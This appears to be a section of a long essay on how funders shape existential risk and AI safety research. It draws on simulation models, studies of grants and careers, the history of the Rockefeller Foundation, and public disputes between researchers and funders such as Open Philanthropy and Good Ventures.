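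A rough calculation shows why. Suppose the rates at which scientists find for the truth have a standard deviation of 15 percentage points, so that about 37 per cent of them find against it more often than for it. A sponsor that can identify these scientists, but still makes half its choices at random, will fund each of them three times as often as anyone else. About 48 per cent of the results it pays for will then support the truth, and the balance of results will slowly shift towards the false view. If a second funder supports a random half of all the scientists in each cycle, the combined share rises to 52 per cent, and the balance shifts towards the truth instead.

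The random funder in this model, like the sponsor, can afford to fund as many scientists as it likes. With a tenth of that budget, it would raise the share of results supporting the truth only to about 49 per cent, which would not be enough. Real funding lotteries also usually draw from proposals that have already passed a quality check, which could bring back some of the bias. Fernández Pinto and Fernández Pinto do not describe scientists leaving or joining the field, so their version shows how a sponsor can shift the evidence but not who gets a career.

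### Does existential risk research fit the model?

These simulations do not measure a real field. Rubin and Šešelja, in *Cognitive Science of Philosophy Symposium*, discuss how far such simple models can guide policy. Rubin uses Holman and Bruner's model as a counterexample to the belief that industry money biases science only by corrupting researchers. Šešelja replies that a model that has passed only a basic plausibility check can supply hypotheses, but relying on it requires evidence about the real phenomenon it represents. By that standard, industrial selection could occur in existential risk research, and how seriously to take it depends on which of the model's assumptions hold there.

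The assumption about training seems realistic. A researcher with a large grant can take on more assistants and supervise more fellows, and they will probably learn her methods. Funders also reasonably look for people whose approach they already find promising.

The model may understate funding's influence, because its unsponsored researchers carry on as before and money does not affect who leaves. A researcher on a twelve-month grant may have to cut back or stop when it ends. If the fifteen unsponsored researchers in the example could manage only 25 trials each, the five sponsored researchers would produce 70 per cent of the output instead of 44 per cent. In *Science Utopia?* (2026), which uses large language models to simulate academic careers over ten years, funding can affect who stays. Researchers in the simulation who explore new topics are at first more likely than others to remain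 active, but become less likely as publication and funding outcomes accumulate.

The assumption that fits existential risk research least well is that the sponsor favours the worse option. A drug company makes money if doctors believe its drug works. An AI company could be in a similar position if research on its products might lead to regulation. Bak-Coleman, O'Connor and colleagues (2025) warn in *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* that technology companies can practise industrial selection, and that the scientists they fund may rise to positions where they influence everyone else's work. But a donor who wants to prevent human extinction gains nothing from being wrong about its likely causes, unless the donor's wealth depends on what the research concludes.

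The same process helps a field if the funder's preference is correct. If the sponsor in the model supported methods that correctly favoured no treatment, then by the same arithmetic 44 per cent of newcomers, instead of 25 per cent, would learn a method that gave the right answer. People who consider AI the greatest danger can argue that something like this has happened, since AI's progress has made Open Philanthropy's early support for AI safety look far-sighted.

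Even a well-chosen preference makes agreement among experts less informative. If nineteen researchers judge a yes-or-no question independently, and each is right 60 per cent of the time, their majority will be right about 81 per cent of the time. If a funder instead picks nineteen people who already share its view, their majority will be right as often as the funder is. That is better than the independent majority if the funder is right 90 per cent of the time, but worse if it is right 70 per cent of the time. An outsider can't easily tell which kind of funder chose the experts, because all nineteen agree either way. Real researchers read the same papers and make some of the same mistakes, so an unselected majority would probably be right less than 81 per cent of the time, which strengthens the case for trusting a good funder.

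A funder can also mislead a field without supporting any false results. *Industrial Distraction* (O'Connor and Freeborn, 2025) analyses how companies fund and share research that is accurate, and often high-quality, but still misleads people on important matters. Philanthropy could have a similar effect by accident. If a field produces a hundred sound papers on AI for every three on nuclear winter, newcomers may think AI is the larger danger partly because they have read more about it. They may be right, but the number of papers reflects what donors chose to fund as well as the size of the risk.

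The basic version of Holman and Bruner's model also has no rival funder. Existential risk research has other funders besides Coefficient Giving, but they may not correct Coefficient's mistakes. If they favour applicants with long publication records, and Coefficient's grants paid for those publications, they will act like the agency that rewarded sponsored output. They are more likely to widen the range of views if they judge a researcher's ideas for themselves and take into account the funding she has already received.

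### Why mistakes about catastrophes last longer

Heart researchers discovered their mistake because a trial counted deaths, and several industry-funded researchers helped lead it. Their involvement supports Holman and Bruner's view that these were honest scientists. The case also shows that a field can recover from industrial selection when someone measures the outcome that matters. In the model, an investigator with an unbiased method would need about 1,560 trials of each option to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference between 0.5 and 0.45. The twenty researchers together run that many trials in about two rounds.

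Nobody can run such a trial on human extinction, and if extinction did occur, nobody would be left to learn from it. Survival provides little evidence either. Suppose one policy leaves humanity with a 0.2 per cent chance of extinction each year, while another reduces it to 0.1 per cent, an enormous improvement. After fifty years of survival, someone who started with even odds on which policy was in force should be only about 51 per cent confident that it was the safer one. In those fifty years, a field funded by annual grants would have gone through fifty rounds of selection.

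Researchers must therefore rely on other signs of success. *Nothing Deceives Like Success* (2026) notes that real scientists judge theories by the data they have collected or by other proxies. Existential risk researchers can study near misses, check short-term forecasts, or test whether an AI model will help someone make a weapon. Some of this feedback is good, as when a safeguard fails a test and its designers learn of the problem within hours. Passing is harder to interpret because the safeguard may still fail in a situation nobody tested, just as the heart drugs suppressed extra beats but patients still died.

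Quick measures also suit people on short contracts. A researcher who must soon apply for her next post has good reason to choose a method that produces results in time. She will publish more than a colleague with a five-year project, and will probably find it easier to win the next grant and train newcomers. A field could come to depend on quick measures this way even if all its funders preferred slower, more reliable ones.

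## What do studies of other fields show about funding and careers?

In Holman and Bruner's model, researchers with more money produce more results and train more of the newcomers. Social scientists have tested parts of this model on real careers, mostly in universities, where some funders let outsiders analyse their records of rejected applicants. Funders of existential risk research rarely publish such records, so evidence from other fields is the best available guide to how large the effects might be.

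### Winning or just missing an early grant

Grant winners usually go on to do better than losers, but they may have been better researchers to begin with. Bol, de Vaan and van de Rijt (2018), in *The Matthew effect in science funding*, dealt with this problem by using a regression discontinuity design, which compares applicants just above and just below the funding line. They studied a Dutch programme that gives recent PhDs €250,000 each, funding everyone who scores above a fixed line and no one below it. Applicants close to the line have almost the same score, so luck largely decides which of them get the money.

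| Later outcome | Just missed the grant | Just won it |
|---|---|---|
| Applied for a mid-career grant | 40% | 59% |
| Won a mid-career grant | 10% | 26% |
| Full professor in 2018, 10 to 16 years later | 19% | 28% |

After eight years, applicants who had narrowly won the original €250,000 grant had received about €180,000 more in later grants than those who had narrowly missed it. Their research did not appear to be better, since publications and citations rose steadily with an applicant's rank and did not jump at the funding line.

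Part of the gap arose because the narrow losers were less likely to apply for a mid-career grant. Among those who did apply, about 44 per cent of the narrow winners (26/59) and 25 per cent of the narrow losers (10/40) succeeded. If the losers had applied as often as the winners and kept their own success rate, about 15 per cent of all the narrow losers would have won, which would have closed a little under a third of the gap. Bol and colleagues found that leaving academia or moving abroad did not explain why the losers applied less. The rest of the gap may have come from reviewers treating the first grant as a sign of quality, from winners having more time to write a good second proposal, or both.

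The effect seems to be smaller elsewhere. In *The Matthew effect and early-career setbacks in research funding*, Vincent Traag and colleagues repeated the comparison with data from six funders in Canada, Britain, Austria and Luxembourg. Of the people who won an early grant, 26 per cent won a later grant from the same funder, compared with 15 per cent of those who lost. Among applicants close to the funding line, the figures were 20 and 18 per cent, so most of the overall gap came from differences between the applicants. The team estimated a probability of about 9 per cent that winning had no positive effect near the line.

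They also used a statistical model of all 109,624 applications to estimate that 36 per cent of funded applicants of average quality would apply again within five years, compared with 29 per cent of unfunded ones. Because previous winners did not get better reviews, RoRI's *Largest study of its kind shows that the ‘Matthew effect’ in science*, a summary from the institute that ran the project, attributes the effect largely to winners applying more often. The effect may be overestimated, since the team could not see whether rejected applicants had gone to a different funder.

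### Does rejection make people better?

A well-known study seems to conflict with this. *Early-career setback and future career impact* (Wang, Jones and Wang, 2019) compared about 1,200 junior scientists who had narrowly won or narrowly missed the main research grant of the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). Those who missed had a more than 10 per cent chance of disappearing permanently from the NIH system. But over the next five years, about 16.1 per cent of the papers by those who carried on were among the most cited in their field, compared with 13.3 per cent of the winners' papers.

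The two findings are compatible because Bol and colleagues measured funding among all applicants, while Wang and colleagues measured citations only among those who stayed in research. A rejected scientist can be less likely to have a research career and still, if she stays, write better papers than the average winner. It is harder to tell whether rejection improved the work of those who stayed or only drove out weaker scientists.

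Losing a few weak researchers would not be enough to explain the American result. Suppose the near misses started out equal to the winners and then lost their weakest tenth, who would have written no highly cited papers. The share of highly cited papers among the rest would rise only from 13.3 to 14.8 per cent. In a similar check, Wang and colleagues removed the weakest winners until both groups had shrunk by the same proportion, found that the near misses were still ahead, and concluded that the setback itself had probably helped.

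Traag's team showed why that check can fail. In a hypothetical example with 100 winners and 100 losers, half of each group write highly cited papers 20 per cent of the time and the other half 10 per cent of the time. Forty winners leave for reasons unrelated to their work, so the remaining 60 are still split evenly between stronger and weaker researchers. Fifty losers leave, all from the weaker half. Removing the ten weakest winners makes the groups equal in size, but the winners now average 16 per cent and the losers 20 per cent, even though rejection improved nobody's work.

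Their data fit this explanation. Among people near the funding line who applied again after five years, those rejected earlier had more citations than those funded earlier. When the team also counted people who never applied again, the two groups had about the same number of citations after the first decision. Over ten years, the rejected applicants' advantage disappeared at every funder. One of the study's reviewers added that even the five-year result seemed to come from a single funder, the Austrian Science Fund. The evidence that early rejection strengthens scientists is therefore much weaker than the evidence that it makes them less likely to apply again.

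### How much an early grant changes

Other studies also find that grants do more for people's funding than for their output. In *Impact of early career medical research funding on subsequent publication outcomes*, Stavropoulou and Viney (2026) followed 814 people who reached the last stage of a UK Medical Research Council competition. The winners later brought in more research money than the losers, but overall they did not publish more or get more citations. Women who won were cited more than women who lost, while there was no clear difference among men. Several women said in interviews that the award had given them protected time, and 14 of the 24 women interviewed had taken maternity leave during the award. The study matched winners and losers on age, earlier publications and other recorded traits. This is weaker than comparing people on either side of a funding cutoff, because the panel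 may have noticed qualities that nobody recorded.

Missing a grant sometimes makes little difference to a career. *The effects of an early career international mobility grant on scientific performance* examines a Dutch scheme that sends young researchers abroad. Rejected applicants were as likely to continue in academia as funded ones, apparently because they found other ways to start a career.

Other ways to continue after a rejection may be harder to find in existential risk research. The field partly resembles the Dutch system that Bol and colleagues studied, where a single funder provides most of the money for young scientists. But the Dutch applicants already had doctorates, and many had universities that might employ them anyway. Someone who is refused a BlueDot grant may have neither a doctorate nor a university job to fall back on. They can more easily get a job outside academia,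 though, and if they join the safety team of an AI company, they remain in the field. Rejection could therefore push more people out of independent research than it did in the Netherlands, but fewer out of the field.

The finding about reapplying probably carries over best to existential risk research, because it depends on how people react to rejection and not on the details of Dutch universities. A 45-minute form makes reapplying quick, but it doesn't help an applicant who has concluded that she isn't good enough. It is unknown whether the effect in this field is closer to the sixteen points found in the Netherlands or the two or three found elsewhere. Comparing applicants just above and below the funding cutoff at one of the field's funders could help answer this.

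Public funding can also end suddenly. *How the 2025 NIH grant terminations varied by researchers' demographic groups* (Oliveira, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports that the NIH terminated 2,291 active grants and withdrew $2.45 billion in early 2025. CIDRAP's *Women, early-career investigators hit hardest by 2025 NIH grant cuts* (2026) reports that the agency froze another 1,534 grants mid-project, and that the cuts disproportionately affected women and early-career researchers. *Before the Exodus?* describes a survey of 916 biomedical PhD students and postdoctoral researchers shortly after the changes began. Barely half said they were likely to stay in academia, 22 percentage points below the share who recalled feeling that way six months earlier.

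The respondents were reporting intentions, and many may have stayed. But the NIH cuts resemble the collapse of FTX in that people lost money through a decision or failure they had no control over, and the youngest had the least to fall back on. Having a government as the main funder did not protect them. A field with several public and private funders would have been safer than one that relied on only public or only private funders.

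### Prestige and where professors come from

An early grant can give a researcher a lasting advantage, but in American universities much also depends on where a person trained. Wapman, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Quantifying hierarchy and dynamics in US faculty hiring and retention*, analysed the records of 295,089 tenured and tenure-track professors at 368 universities between 2011 and 2020. Of those with American doctorates, 80 per cent had trained at 20.4 per cent of the universities that produced any of them. Five universities (Berkeley, Harvard, Michigan, Wisconsin-Madison and Stanford) had trained more than one in eight of them.

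Wapman and colleagues ranked a department as prestigious if other prestigious departments hired its graduates. Depending on the field, only 5 to 23 per cent of professors worked at a more prestigious university than the one where they trained. Large universities produce more professors, so the team shuffled the hiring records at random while keeping the number of graduates and jobs at each university the same. The real hierarchy was steeper than the shuffled ones in 94 of 107 fields.

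The gap also widened after hiring, so someone who looked only at hiring committees would have missed part of it. Professors from universities that train few academics were nearly twice as likely to leave in a given year as those from the universities that train most of them.

These findings do not show that the committees were unfair. Daniel Larremore, who worked on the study, told Rini of *Physics Magazine* that a system based on merit would also produce some centres that train more faculty than others. Good students go to famous departments, which have the money to help them improve. Wapman and colleagues say that their data do not identify causes.

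Some concentration is almost inevitable in existential risk research, because the field has far fewer places to train than the roughly 79 universities that make up a fifth of the American universities in the study. A handful of programmes could supply most of its researchers even if they chose applicants perfectly. The effect on ideas may still be similar. Wapman and colleagues calculate that a typical professor will train 2.4 times fewer future professors than their own doctoral supervisor did, so methods spread mainly from the top down. If MATS mentors have a similar position, their views about which problems matter will reach far more people than the views of someone who supervises one student in Nairobi. A famous degree probably matters less in this field than it does for American professors, because so many of the jobs are outside academia.

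### When a star scientist dies

A prominent researcher can also unintentionally affect who enters a field. *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin, 2019) studied 452 eminent life scientists who died while still active. It used keywords to identify the small subfields each had worked in, and compared these before and after the death with similar subfields whose leading scientists had lived.

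After a star scientist died, the star's former collaborators published 20.7 per cent fewer papers in the subfield than they would otherwise have done. Outsiders, who had never worked with the star, published 8.6 per cent more, and within five years they had made up for the whole decline. The newcomers mostly came from other fields and tended not to cite the star. Outsiders' output of papers in the top 1 per cent for citations rose by about 38 per cent, while their output of little-cited papers did not rise. The results were similar whether the star had died suddenly or after a long illness.

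Azoulay and colleagues found little sign that stars had used their control over grants or journals to keep outsiders away. Outsiders seemed reluctant to challenge them. This resembles a chilling effect, but outsiders may simply have avoided problems that someone excellent was already working on. However, fewer outsiders arrived where the star's collaborators formed a tight network or held positions that let them limit access to funding and journals.

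Existential risk research is closer to those exceptions than to biomedicine as a whole, because some of its senior people help choose who gets grants. An outsider who wanted to replace a dominant approach would probably have to ask its supporters for money, or at least ask funders who consult them. In biomedicine, by contrast, the newcomers won NIH grants for their work. But Azoulay and colleagues warn against applying their results to fields with a different structure, and AI safety has not needed the deaths of leading researchers to attract outsiders rapidly. Fast growth may weaken the first generation's influence, or strengthen it if newcomers learn the subject in programmes the first generation runs.

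### The Rockefeller Foundation and molecular biology

Historians have long debated whether a patron can redirect a whole science, a question that studies of individual grants cannot answer, in the case of molecular biology. In 1932 the Rockefeller Foundation, one of the few large private funders of research at the time, put the mathematician Warren Weaver in charge of its natural science programme. Weaver believed that the methods of physics and chemistry could transform the study of life, and he moved most of the programme's money towards that aim. The foundation's annual report for 1938 called this work "molecular biology", a name few biologists would have recognised then. The historian Lily Kay estimated that the foundation spent about $25 million on the programme in the United States between 1932 and 1959.

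Weaver worked much like many AI safety grantmakers today. He travelled between laboratories, asked scientists he trusted about other scientists, and tended to back people more than detailed plans. His programme paid for expensive instruments and fellowships. One fellowship brought the physicist Max Delbrück from Germany to the California Institute of Technology (Caltech), where he began studying the genetics of viruses that infect bacteria.

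The programme also changed what established scientists worked on. Linus Pauling, a Caltech chemist, had been studying the structure of minerals. He later recalled that Weaver had made clear the foundation was interested in living things. Pauling took up haemoglobin and went on to discover one of the basic structures of proteins. A group around the Cambridge biochemist Joseph Needham wanted an institute for a more theoretical biology that would explain how embryos take shape, but the foundation declined to build it.

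Historians disagree about how much credit or blame Weaver deserves. Robert Kohler describes a partnership in which Weaver chose and encouraged people but depended on them for ideas. Pnina Abir-Am argued in 1982 that the foundation had received far too much credit. In her view, the foundation moved physicists' equipment into biology, favoured people with established reputations, and overlooked more original thinkers such as Needham's group. Several scholars replied that she had undervalued the new tools and Weaver's judgement. Kay agreed that the foundation's choices had drawbacks, but thought its influence had been great. She argued that the foundation and Caltech's leaders shared an ambition to use biology to manage society, and that their alliance led a generation of researchers to look for the secret of life in proteins.

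Much of this dispute concerns what would have happened in the 1930s without Weaver's grants. The grants clearly affected particular careers, including Pauling's and Delbrück's. But physicists were becoming interested in biology for their own reasons, and a similar science might have appeared a few years later with different leaders. There is no way to test this. Needham's proposed institute is even harder to judge because it was never established.

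Weaver's case is the closest historical parallel to Open Philanthropy's early support for AI safety. In both cases, a foundation had a strong idea of what a field should become and funded it before most universities took an interest. Two things limited Weaver's influence, and both are weaker in existential risk research. Pauling was already a professor when he changed direction, so he risked his research budget but not his livelihood. Biologists could also test a proposed structure against X-ray photographs, whoever had paid for the work. A modern grantmaker may be able to steer a field further than Weaver did if its recipients live on the grants and study questions that have no such test.

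### Donors tend to stay where they are

The Rockefeller Foundation supported some laboratories for many years, and such long-term support is common. In *Mapping Philanthropic Support of Science*, Shekhtman, Gates and Barabási (2022) used American tax records from 2010 to 2019 to trace 926,124 grants, worth $208 billion, involving universities and research institutions. A donor that gave to an organisation one year had a 69 per cent chance of giving again the next. After seven years of giving, the chance was nearly 90 per cent. If donors had chosen recipients at random, only 8 per cent of the relationships would have repeated.

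Renewal rates may rise with years of giving because donors grow more attached, or because less committed donors drop out sooner. Suppose half of all donors have a 90 per cent chance of renewing each year and the other half have a 48 per cent chance. On average, 69 per cent renew after the first year. By the seventh year, nearly all the donors in the second group have dropped out, so the renewal rate among those who remain is about 89 per cent, even though no individual donor has become more likely to renew. Under either explanation, recipients can expect that a donor who has stayed for several years will probably stay for another.

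Donors also favoured recipients in their own state. About 49 per cent of the money stayed in the donor's state, compared with the 4.5 per cent that Shekhtman and colleagues would expect if location made no difference. Some foundations exist to help their local area, but even 27 large foundations with a declared scientific mission gave an average of 30 per cent of their money within their own state. They may have known the researchers nearby. Donors' choices also overlapped. Two funders that shared one recipient were 135 times as likely as a random pair to share another.

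These figures describe grants to institutions, and much of the money went to things other than research, such as buildings and scholarships. A university can have a loyal donor while employing each of its junior researchers on a one-year contract. In existential risk research, an established organisation such as MATS may therefore be much more secure than the people who pass through it. The overlap between donors also means that counting funders can mislead. If donors overlap in the same way in existential risk research, a new foundation is more likely to support groups that already have a donor than groups that have none. Such overlap does less harm in American science as a whole, where more than 7,000 donors each gave at least $1 million over the decade.

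### Sponsors who want a particular answer

Drug companies, unlike most of the donors in those tax records, have a stake in what the research finds. In 2017 Andreas Lundh and colleagues reviewed 75 papers on how company sponsorship relates to study results for Cochrane, an organisation that combines the results of medical studies. Company-sponsored studies of drugs and medical devices were about 27 per cent more likely than others to report that the product worked, and about 34 per cent more likely to reach a favourable conclusion. They were no worse on most standard checks of quality, and better at concealing from patients and doctors who had received which treatment.

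So the bias probably entered in ways those checks do not cover. A company can compare its drug with a weak rival, choose a dose that favors its drug, or leave a disappointing trial unpublished. Companies may also sponsor trials mainly of drugs they already have reason to think will work, in which case part of the difference is not bias. The antiarrhythmic drugs passed well-run trials that measured the wrong outcome, and the same could have happened in many of the studies Lundh's team reviewed.

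Sponsors can also pay for research on other subjects. *The Grey Hoodie Project* (Abdalla and Abdalla, 2021) describes how American tobacco companies set up a research council whose stated purpose was to study smoking and health. In 1986 the council boasted of having spent more than $130 million and produced nearly 2,600 papers. Most of its money went to research unrelated to the health effects of tobacco, and its staff refused proposals that acknowledged smoking was dangerous. Many of the scientists it funded did good work. The public learned of the strategy only when lawsuits forced the companies to release their files.

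Abdalla and Abdalla asked how many academics who write about AI ethics have taken money from large technology companies. They searched the websites and CVs of computer science faculty at Toronto, MIT, Stanford and Berkeley. Of 49 who had published on AI ethics, 33 gave enough information to tell. Nineteen of the 33 (58 per cent) had received company grants or awards. When Abdalla and Abdalla included past jobs and support during graduate study, 32 of the 33 had some financial tie.

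The 58 per cent figure is imprecise because 16 people had incomplete records. If none of them had received company grants, the share would be 39 per cent, and if all of them had, it would be 71 per cent. Among faculty who worked on AI in general, the share with direct company funding was also 58 per cent, so those who wrote about ethics were no more or less likely to have it. Abdalla and Abdalla show that the opportunity for influence was widespread at four elite universities. They did not measure whether funded researchers reached different conclusions, and they do not claim that the companies intended to influence anyone.

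In *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact*, Gnewuch and Ruas (2025) examined 49,811 papers from ten leading AI conferences. They identified funders from the papers' acknowledgements, so they will have missed any support not mentioned there. Companies funded about 10 per cent of the papers published between 2018 and 2022, public and non-profit bodies funded 51 per cent, and the rest listed no funding. Of the company-funded papers, 12 per cent became highly cited, compared with 4 per cent of those with other funding and 2 per cent of those with none. Together, these figures imply that companies funded about 30 per cent of the highly cited papers.

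Companies may have picked the best teams, or paid for computing power that made better work possible, so the money did not necessarily cause the citations. A newcomer who starts with the most cited papers will still encounter company-funded research three times as often as its share of the literature would suggest. That is enough for industrial selection to affect what people learn, but we cannot infer from it whether they learn anything false.

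Like Holman and Bruner's model, the drug trials are a better guide to research that AI companies fund or carry out on their own systems than to research that Moskovitz or Tallinn funds. In AI as a whole, public and non-profit money supports about five times as many conference papers as company money does. AI safety has less public funding to offset company money, and many of its best-paid jobs are at AI companies. A researcher who studies whether a system is dangerous may need the developer's permission to examine it properly, and may also hope to work for that developer soon.

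## What have researchers reported about pressure from funders, and what have funders replied?

A researcher who hopes for a grant or a job has a reason not to criticise the people who might offer it. Since 2019, several people in existential risk research have complained publicly that donors influence what their colleagues write or study, and some funders have replied. Most of the emails and grant files that could settle these disputes remain private, so the evidence is mostly what each side has chosen to say.

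### Cremer and Kemp's paper

Carla Zoe Cremer of the Future of Humanity Institute and Luke Kemp of the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk first posted *Democratising Risk* online in December 2021. They criticised what they called the "techno-utopian approach", which combines transhumanism, strong longtermism and total utilitarianism (the view that the best world is the one with the most total well-being). On this approach, the ideal future is one in which advanced technology supports vast numbers of happy beings, and permanently failing to reach it would be an existential catastrophe.

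They thought this outlook appealed to important funders, and cited essays by Holden Karnofsky, then co-chief executive of Open Philanthropy. To show how far it dominated the field, they noted that two of Bostrom's papers had 1,046 citations between them, while a 2018 paper proposing an alternative had 24. They called the comparison imperfect, and the 2018 paper was much newer. Adjusted for age, Bostrom's papers still averaged about 39 citations each per year, compared with about 8 for the 2018 paper.

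In a post published alongside the paper, Cremer and Kemp said that they had lost sleep, friends, collaborators and mentors through writing it. Some people who read drafts told them that the field was already diverse and welcomed criticism. According to Cremer and Kemp, the same people then tried to stop them from publishing, largely out of fear of offending funders. Many were senior scholars, who said in private that criticising central figures in effective altruism could cost them money from sources such as Open Philanthropy. Cremer and Kemp added, "We don't know if these concerns are warranted."

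Cremer and Kemp named nobody and published no messages, so outsiders can't tell how many people objected, or whether the reported attempts to stop the paper were threats or strongly worded advice. The posted version was the twenty-eighth, and more than twenty people had commented on drafts, about half of them chosen because they were likely to be sceptical. Cremer and Kemp also wrote that the best predictor of a hostile response was how strongly a reviewer identified with effective altruism. That is an impression based on about twenty people, and committed effective altruists may also have had more objections because they knew the ideas better.

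Several funders replied in comments under the post. The philosopher William MacAskill, a founder of effective altruism, said it pained him that people had discouraged the pair, and offered to help find money for critical work. Another grantmaker promised that such criticism "wouldn't count as a black mark" in any of his decisions. A third wrote that whoever had warned the pair "didn't speak for Open Philanthropy", and saw no reason for them to have considered withholding the paper. The head of EA Funds, which makes grants from pooled donations, was also interested in funding critiques.

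These promises have some value because anyone who later suspected retaliation could quote them publicly. But they came after publication, too late to reassure the people who had advised against publishing. They also still allow a funder to reject a critic whose work it considers poor, and some readers did consider this paper poor.

A reader using the name Rubi thought Cremer and Kemp's paper had taken on too much. Rubi also thought they often asserted that there was a case against the techno-utopian approach without making it, and ignored its defenders' replies. Rubi saw this as the main reason for the paper's hostile reception. Another reader objected to the paper's "arguments for degrowth", and someone replied that it never mentions economic growth. Others defended the degrowth reading because the paper questions whether technological progress has to continue.

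Rubi also argued that funders have a responsibility to limit the reach of wrong arguments that would cause harm if people believed them, but did not think this paper justified cutting anyone's funding. Several readers found the principle alarming. One said that funders should judge researchers on the quality of their work and never on whether they agree with the funder. Someone replied that an animal rights organisation may reasonably prefer applicants who care about animals. The first reader doubted that the organisation could limit itself to that preference, and thought its staff might end up rewarding agreement on narrower questions, such as whether to improve farms or abolish them.

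Kemp and Cremer both continued to publish. Kemp led a widely discussed paper on catastrophic climate change in 2022 and published a book about societal collapse in 2025. Cremer criticised effective altruism's leaders again in Vox in 2023, after FTX collapsed. Their later work shows that critics could remain visible, but not which grants or invitations they would otherwise have received.

The episode is fairly good evidence of a chilling effect, but it does not show that a funder excluded anyone. Cremer and Kemp say the pressure came from colleagues, some of whom could have lost money themselves if a funder had blamed a whole institute for one paper. Other people told the pair that they agreed with them but did not want to be named. If a senior colleague had blocked the paper because of its views, that would have been overt exclusion by the colleague, even if Open Philanthropy would have welcomed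 publication.

### Lentzos on biosecurity

In 2019, Filippa Lentzos, a biosecurity researcher at King's College London, argued that heavy spending on one kind of risk could permanently change how people in a field think, and that Open Philanthropy had become powerful in biosecurity faster than scholars could study its influence. Biosecurity covers natural outbreaks and laboratory accidents as well as deliberate attacks. Open Philanthropy was especially interested in global biological catastrophes, which Lentzos considered extremely unlikely. She thought the work it funded was taking up much of the field's experienced staff.

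Nobody disputed that Open Philanthropy was spending heavily, but Lentzos gave few concrete examples of harm. A reader who had spoken to other biosecurity researchers offered some support for the criticism. The reader said these researchers were glad to have a major new funder but wary of how suddenly it had changed which research was easy to fund, and that some established scientists had moved into research on global catastrophes. The reader withheld details to protect people who had spoken in confidence, so nobody else can check the report.

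Open Philanthropy's defenders replied that governments steer research too. Politicians face elections every few years and future generations cannot vote, so private donors may be well placed to pay for what governments neglect. One of these defenders, who advised philanthropists for a living, admitted to being biased.

The disagreement depends heavily on how likely the worst cases are. If a pandemic that kills four billion people has a 1 in 10,000 chance of happening each year, the expected toll is 400,000 deaths a year, far more than the 50,000 a year from outbreaks that kill 100,000 people every second year. If the chance is one in a million, the expected toll falls to 4,000 a year and the smaller outbreaks matter more. Lentzos had argued for years that terrorists would struggle to make a weapon capable of mass killing and had little interest in doing so. Covid-19, which arrived soon after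 her article, did little to settle the argument because it killed well under 1 per cent of humanity and was not a terrorist attack.

If Lentzos was right about the effect on the field, it was structural selection, with scientists moving towards the available grants much as Linus Pauling did when the Rockefeller Foundation offered to pay for biology. She did not accuse Open Philanthropy of refusing money to people who disagreed with it. Her established university position made it easier for her to criticise a major funder than it would have been for a newcomer living on its grants.

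### A call for pluralism

By 2023 some researchers were making a complaint like Lentzos's about existential risk research as a whole. *Statement on Pluralism in Existential Risk Studies* (Futerman and colleagues, 2023) came out of a four-day workshop that May involving the Future of Humanity Institute and the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk. Gideon Futerman of Oxford was its principal author, and eighteen people signed it. The signatories wanted the power to support different approaches to be "distributed among the community rather than allocated by a few actors and funders".

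Their main argument was that evidence on existential risk is too sparse for anyone to make a decisive case for one approach, so the field should support several as a hedge. They named neglected disciplines such as archaeology, anthropology and peace studies, and wanted more people from outside the United States and northern Europe. They admitted that pluralism would take time and money, cause more conflict, and make it harder for the field to agree on priorities.

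The unevenness that Futerman and colleagues described would count as structural selection. They traced it partly to global inequality, which keeps some people from ever entering the field. They did not accuse any funder of punishing anyone or give figures on who had received money. Funders would find such a general statement easy to endorse but hard to act on, since it did not specify how to share power.

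The published objections came mostly from other members of the community. One reader wanted a list of which views deserved more attention and which did not. Another suspected that the signatories wanted more left-wing environmentalists and would not welcome Trump supporters. Futerman called this an unfair accusation of bad faith. A commenter who seemed to know the Cambridge centre well said that it was meant to be pluralistic, but that its more activist members attracted most of the attention and crowded out quieter dissenters. The commenter argued that spreading money more widely would not solve that problem, because confident people would still be better at asking for it.

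The statement's signatories included staff at several of the field's best-known centres, among them Anders Sandberg of the Future of Humanity Institute, so people inside the field could call for its funders to have less power under their own names. But several signatories held senior posts, and the statement didn't name a funder. A junior researcher with a complaint about a particular grantmaker would have been taking a greater risk.

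### Good Ventures leaves some areas

The next dispute was over Good Ventures' 2024 announcement that it would stop funding a handful of areas, which made up less than 5 per cent of its annual grants, and would not take on new causes for the time being. The areas included the welfare of wild animals and insects, and "digital minds", the question of whether AI systems could have experiences that matter morally. Even a cut of this size can be a serious loss for recipients. If Good Ventures was giving about $600 million a year on Open Philanthropy's advice, as one critic estimated, 5 per cent would have been $30 million, enough to pay 300 people $100,000 each.

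That critic, Oliver Habryka, runs Lightcone Infrastructure and described the new policy as a blacklist of certain methods, associations and conclusions. His organisation could no longer receive money from Good Ventures, even though it worked on AI safety, which Good Ventures still supported. He also said that Open Philanthropy's staff had discouraged him for years from working on the Survival and Flourishing Fund and on Lightspeed Grants, a project to help more donors give to the field. He conceded that the staff might reasonably have expected Jaan Tallinn to pay for these projects. Habryka had a stake in the argument because he had just lost a funder, but he also knew more than most people about how the funding worked.

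Dustin Moskovitz answered him publicly and at length. Moskovitz said that grants took up his energy and attention as well as his money, because he felt responsible for what recipients did. He had therefore stopped funding areas where he had little conviction and saw a high potential for trouble. He had made broad cuts because he had no time to assess every recipient himself and no longer trusted Open Philanthropy's judgement enough to leave all the choices to its staff. He hoped other donors would take over some of the work.

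Moskovitz also wanted to stop being responsible for the rationality community, the network around the forum LessWrong. Its members try to judge an idea separately from the person who holds it, and he thought this norm made room for people with fringe opinions. Habryka replied that the community was very selective about whom it respected, and that Good Ventures could judge Lightcone by its effect on AI risk without approving of everyone around it.

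When Good Ventures stopped funding insect welfare, it dropped a topic without singling anyone out, so this was structural selection. Lightcone's case is different because Good Ventures kept funding AI safety. If Lightcone lost its grants because of the community it belonged to, the decision fits the definition of overt exclusion, although Moskovitz was open about his reasons and was free to spend his money elsewhere.

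Moskovitz also gave unusually direct evidence of a chilling effect. He accepted that his decisions had had one on Open Philanthropy's staff, if Habryka was right about how they felt. He said he had not intended it and would try to reduce it. Despite their disagreement, Moskovitz later agreed to put money into Lightcone Commons, which Habryka launched in 2026.

### Do grantees have to agree with their funder?

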